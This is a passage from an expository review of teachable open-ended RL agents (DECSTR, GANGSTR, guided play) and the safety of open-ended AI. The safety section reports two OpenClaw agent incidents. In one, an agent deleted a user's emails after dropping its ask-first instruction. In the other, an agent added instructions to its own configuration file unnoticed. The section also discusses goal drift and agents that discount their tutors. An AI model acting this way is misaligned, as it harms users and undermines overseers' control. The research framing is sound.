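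The grid agent's missing goal, "visit every cell once", could also become a sub-task if the agent had a feature that tracked visited cells and a full tour sometimes led to reward. Friendship is more doubtful, because the robot could learn to keep people company because they charge it, but most people wouldn't call someone a friend who valued them only for that. To get closer, a designer would have to put more of what people care about into the reward itself, as evolution may have done with play. The designer would then face the original problem of writing a reward function, and this one would have to work for the agent's whole lifetime. OaK also relies on the reward hypothesis, so the exceptions to that hypothesis apply to OaK too.

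The world may matter even more than the reward. Sutton's examples of problems that people set themselves, quoted in The Tech, are playing soccer, riding a bicycle and using a foreign language. Other people invented all of these, and a child who grew up alone would be unlikely to come up with any of them. Javed accepts that an agent should experience human culture and learn from it.

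## Teachable agents: people shaping the goals an agent sets itself

People get many of their goals from others, partly through teaching. Sigaud and colleagues ask where an open-ended learner's tasks and rewards should come from, and build their answer around teaching. They imagine an agent that decides everything for itself and ignores what people need, which would make it useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose an agent that sets its own goals but lets people influence them. This is meant to avoid those problems without the endless supervision that a fully taught agent needs.

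### Two points of influence

A tutor can affect how an agent represents its goals or which goals it chooses. Suppose a household robot sets itself goals about the positions of single objects. If someone sees the result of one attempt and says that the table is laid, the robot can gain a new kind of goal. A suggestion to lay the table tomorrow affects which goal the robot chooses, but only if it can already represent a laid table. In IMAGINE, the partner affected how the agent represented goals, since the agent built them from whatever the partner described.

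Teachable agents are modeled on guided play, in which a child explores and an adult occasionally steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. Education researchers distinguish it from direct instruction, where an adult sets each step, and from free play, where children explore alone. Sigaud and colleagues cite evidence that children learn best through guided play. ELTE Babalabor's *Exploring the unknown* describes research in which an adult showed children one of a new toy's four hidden features, and reports that such demonstrations can limit what children find out for themselves.

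Good tutors also aim at the right level of difficulty. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the things a learner can do with help but not yet alone the "zone of proximal development". Sigaud and colleagues draw heavily on a study of 30 children building a pyramid from blocks. The children played freely before the tutoring began. None of them copied the tutor blindly, and they imitated only actions they could already perform fairly well.

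Two agents that also play with blocks give a partial answer to whether any of this applies to reinforcement learning.

### DECSTR: goals as relations between blocks

Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, built DECSTR, a simulated robot arm with three blocks. Nine predicates describe the scene. Three cover whether each pair of blocks is close together, and six cover whether one block is above another. A goal assigns true or false to all nine, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but only 35 are physically possible (two blocks can't each be above the other, for instance). The agent rewards itself when the scene matches its goal.

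The researchers argue that a list of predicates is easier to write than a list of goals with their rewards, because the engineer doesn't have to work out which combinations are possible. XLand's list has the same advantage and limits.

DECSTR learns to move blocks before it learns any language. It picks goals from the arrangements it has already seen, choosing among them by success rate and learning progress. After an initial period, the tutor, a program, starts 21% of episodes with a stack of two blocks and 9% with a stack of three, and it places a block in the gripper at the start of half of all episodes. The tutor doesn't suggest goals at this stage, but its setups let the agent see stacks before it can build them. The agent mastered all 35 arrangements, reaching a 95% success rate after about 1.2 million episodes. Agents without this help did significantly worse.

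The tutor starts to speak only after this, describing one change in each of 5,000 episodes in simple sentences such as "get red above green". A neural network learns from these descriptions to turn a sentence into goals that would satisfy it. One instruction usually fits many arrangements, so if the agent fails at one it can try another. The agent carried out 89% of instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five. A comparison agent that learned directly from the sentences stayed at 76% even with more attempts, because it never learned to stack.

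So a person can put DECSTR's skills to use, but the instructions arrive too late to influence which skills it acquires.

### GANGSTR and Help Me Explore

The next agent, GANGSTR, takes suggestions while it is still learning. *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) gave it five blocks and the same two relations, which makes 30 predicates. These allow about a billion combinations, of which roughly 70,000 are physically possible. Every episode starts with all the blocks on the table, so the agent never begins with a tower already built.

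GANGSTR keeps a map of the block arrangements it has seen. It links two arrangements if moving a single block turns one into the other, and it estimates a success rate for each link. The agent multiplies these rates to estimate the chance that a route will succeed. Two moves with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45, while a detour of three moves at 0.9 each gives 0.73, so the detour is more likely to succeed.

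On its own, the agent draws its goals at random from this map. It can't aim for a tower of five if it has never seen one, and random movements are very unlikely to produce one. The tutor, again a program, helps as follows:

1. It compares the agent's discoveries with its own complete map and looks for a familiar arrangement that is one move away from an unfamiliar one.
2. It suggests the familiar one, say a tower of three.
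3. If the agent gets there, the tutor suggests the unfamiliar neighbour, say a tower of four.
4. If the agent fails at the tower of four, it stores the pair of goals. In half of its later episodes alone, it goes back to a stored pair and tries both goals in order.

The researchers tested the agent on 11 kinds of arrangement, such as towers of various heights and a pyramid beside a small tower, with five training runs for each amount of tutoring.

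| Episodes with the tutor | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Never found towers of four or five |
| 0.1% | Began to master complex arrangements |
| 0.2% | Learned all 11 kinds |
| 20% | Learned all 11 kinds quickly |
| 100% | Learned more slowly than with 5% or 20% |

A mixture worked better than either extreme, as one would expect from guided play. Returning to failed suggestions was important when help was scarce, and agents that couldn't do so struggled at 0.2% tutoring.

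A rule for choosing goals could not fully replace the tutor. One comparison agent chose its goals by learning progress, using categories that the researchers had supplied. It did better than the agent that chose at random but still did not master every goal, because an agent can only measure its progress on goals it has already found.

The tutor intervenes in 0.2% of episodes, or one in 500. The system runs 12,000 episodes between tests, so the tutor steps in about 24 times in each interval, which a patient person might manage. A person would find it harder to match the tutor's knowledge, because the tutor knows every possible arrangement and exactly which ones the agent has seen.

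Akakzia and colleagues' conclusion that GANGSTR masters all possible configurations goes further than their test, which covered at most 1,320 of the 70,000. The 11 kinds they tested contain at most 120 arrangements each.

The goal space is also bounded. With 20% tutoring, the tutor ran out of suggestions about 30% of the way through training, so even a taught agent reaches the kind of end point Sigaud and colleagues warned about. The tutor can't add a predicate either. Five blocks in a straight line and five in a gentle curve can have the same 30 predicate values, so nobody can teach GANGSTR to prefer the line.

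### The unmet items on the checklist

Sigaud and colleagues drew up a list of 19 properties of children, tutors and the exchanges between them, and rated existing agents on each. GANGSTR with its tutor fully met 11. One of these was open-ended learning, which is a generous mark for an agent with a finite set of goals. Their table marks six properties as missing from IMAGINE, DECSTR and GANGSTR alike:

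- noticing that someone is teaching, for example from eye contact or exaggerated gestures
- learning by watching people who aren't trying to teach
- working out why a tutor chose a particular signal, which they call pragmatic learning
- learning from demonstrations that a tutor has adapted to the learner
- learning from a tutor who performs the task
- asking questions, or telling the tutor what it has understood

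The paper's text credits GANGSTR with the fifth of these, but its table does not. The table looks right, because GANGSTR's tutor only names goals and never moves a block. All three agents had at best a preliminary command of language.

A pragmatic learner considers why the tutor chose a particular demonstration. Suppose a tutor puts a red block on top of a blue one. The goal might be "red on blue" or just "red near blue", and the scene satisfies both. But a tutor who only wanted the blocks near each other would usually push them together, and might stack them one time in ten. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the probability of "red on blue" is now 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. A learner that ignores the tutor's reasons would still put it at 50%.

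*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) addresses this item together with adapted demonstrations. Language has changed the most since 2021. Sigaud and colleagues already saw an opportunity in large language models, and agents such as LMA3 and the one in *MAGELLAN* are now built around a language model. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023) studies agents that set their own goals in a text world, where a partner's comments after an episode can become future goals. Fluent agents still need a tutor, though. Most of the language models that Molinaro and colleagues tested in the potion game chose goals quite differently from people when left on their own.

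GANGSTR also drops whatever it is doing to pursue every suggestion immediately. Sigaud and colleagues want future agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own instead, which would make some agents more teachable than others, as with children. Roboticists had worked on parts of this problem long before. Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) built a robot, Leo, that could switch between learning something new, practising and exploring in response to its own motivations or a person's hint. Nguyen and Oudeyer, in *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?*, let a robot decide when to ask for help and which teacher to ask.

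### Control against creativity

The proposal mentions only in passing that a fully autonomous agent might be dangerous. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) discuss the danger at length in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the system's rules actually encourage, and what the resulting agents come to want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer tries to write what they want directly into the rules. In an open-ended system, the rules are only a guess about what will lead to good results, so the three can differ more.

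Their main example is biological evolution, which favours survival and reproduction, while people want food, sex and company. Hunger once kept people alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such a gap is always bad. Much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because people don't devote themselves to having as many descendants as possible. An agent that departs from its designer's incentives might therefore become better or worse, and preventing every departure could also prevent the creativity that made the system worth building.

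Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether people can steer such a process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues see human input as one hope for safer systems but warn that it can be far too expensive. They offer few firm recommendations.

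Hughes and colleagues think open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI, but they say researchers have yet to work out how to direct such a system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness. An open-ended system is unpredictable by design and often lacks the editable objective that an ordinary agent has. In their view, a person can guide it only if it also brings unexpected and important results to that person's attention. They add that a system people can no longer understand would stop being open-ended for them, because they could no longer learn from it. On this view, keeping people informed helps make the system useful as well as safe.

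The most recent of these arguments is also the most worried. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, point out that a safety check can expire. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from a product A of the system, and let ε be the most harm anyone should accept. The check fails if, for some later times t′ < t*,

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t*) > ε

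The formula describes a failure in which the next product looks safe but a later one does not. It does not show that this failure will happen. For example, a system that wrote ever stranger poems could stay unpredictable forever and never become dangerous.

Two incidents with agents running on the OpenClaw software show how an agent can lose or rewrite the guidance people gave it, though neither agent was fully open-ended. One had instructions to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software discarded that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. The other reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

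Sheth and colleagues also consider the objection that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They reasonably answer that coordination in a controlled setting doesn't prove long-term safety. Their own claim that safety, speed and novelty always trade off against one another is plausible but also unproven.

### What teaching could and could not prevent

These arguments conflate three worries that teaching affects differently. An agent's goal space may contain harmful goals, its standard for what is worth doing may drift, and its teachers may lose track of what it has learned.

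Teaching can help most against harmful goals, because it influences which goals the agent represents and pursues, but the existing methods would need changes. GANGSTR's tutor can suggest goals but can't forbid any, so an arrangement the agent finds by accident stays on its list of goals permanently. IMAGINE's partner can avoid mentioning a harmful goal, but the agent may still form it by swapping words in other goals.

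Drift is harder to deal with, because a tutor can correct it only by staying involved, and only if the agent keeps taking suggestions. GANGSTR could not learn to ignore its tutor, because the researchers fixed the share of tutored episodes and the agent followed every suggestion. An agent that weighed suggestions against its own interests, as Sigaud and colleagues would like, would be more realistic, but it could also gradually give its tutor's suggestions less weight.

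Teaching can't solve the third problem, because teaching only works well once that problem is solved. A tutor who doesn't know what the agent can do can't suggest a suitable next step. People can easily read goals such as "red above green", but the agent can't report what it has understood, and that inability matters for safety as well as for learning. Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems whose purpose includes teaching their human observers, so that the agent and the person would teach each other.

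The experiments with DECSTR and GANGSTR didn't test any of these protections. Akakzia and colleagues say that human intervention is crucial for safer robots, but they measured how many arrangements the agent could build. Their simulated tutor always kept track of the agent. The three papers on safety present arguments but no new experiments.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark that would suit such a test. A system has to find as many desirable results as possible without producing any from a forbidden list. With GANGSTR, researchers could forbid every tower that includes the red block, give the tutor a way to object, and count how often the agent builds one anyway. They could then remove the tutor and keep counting to see whether the tutor's effect lasts.
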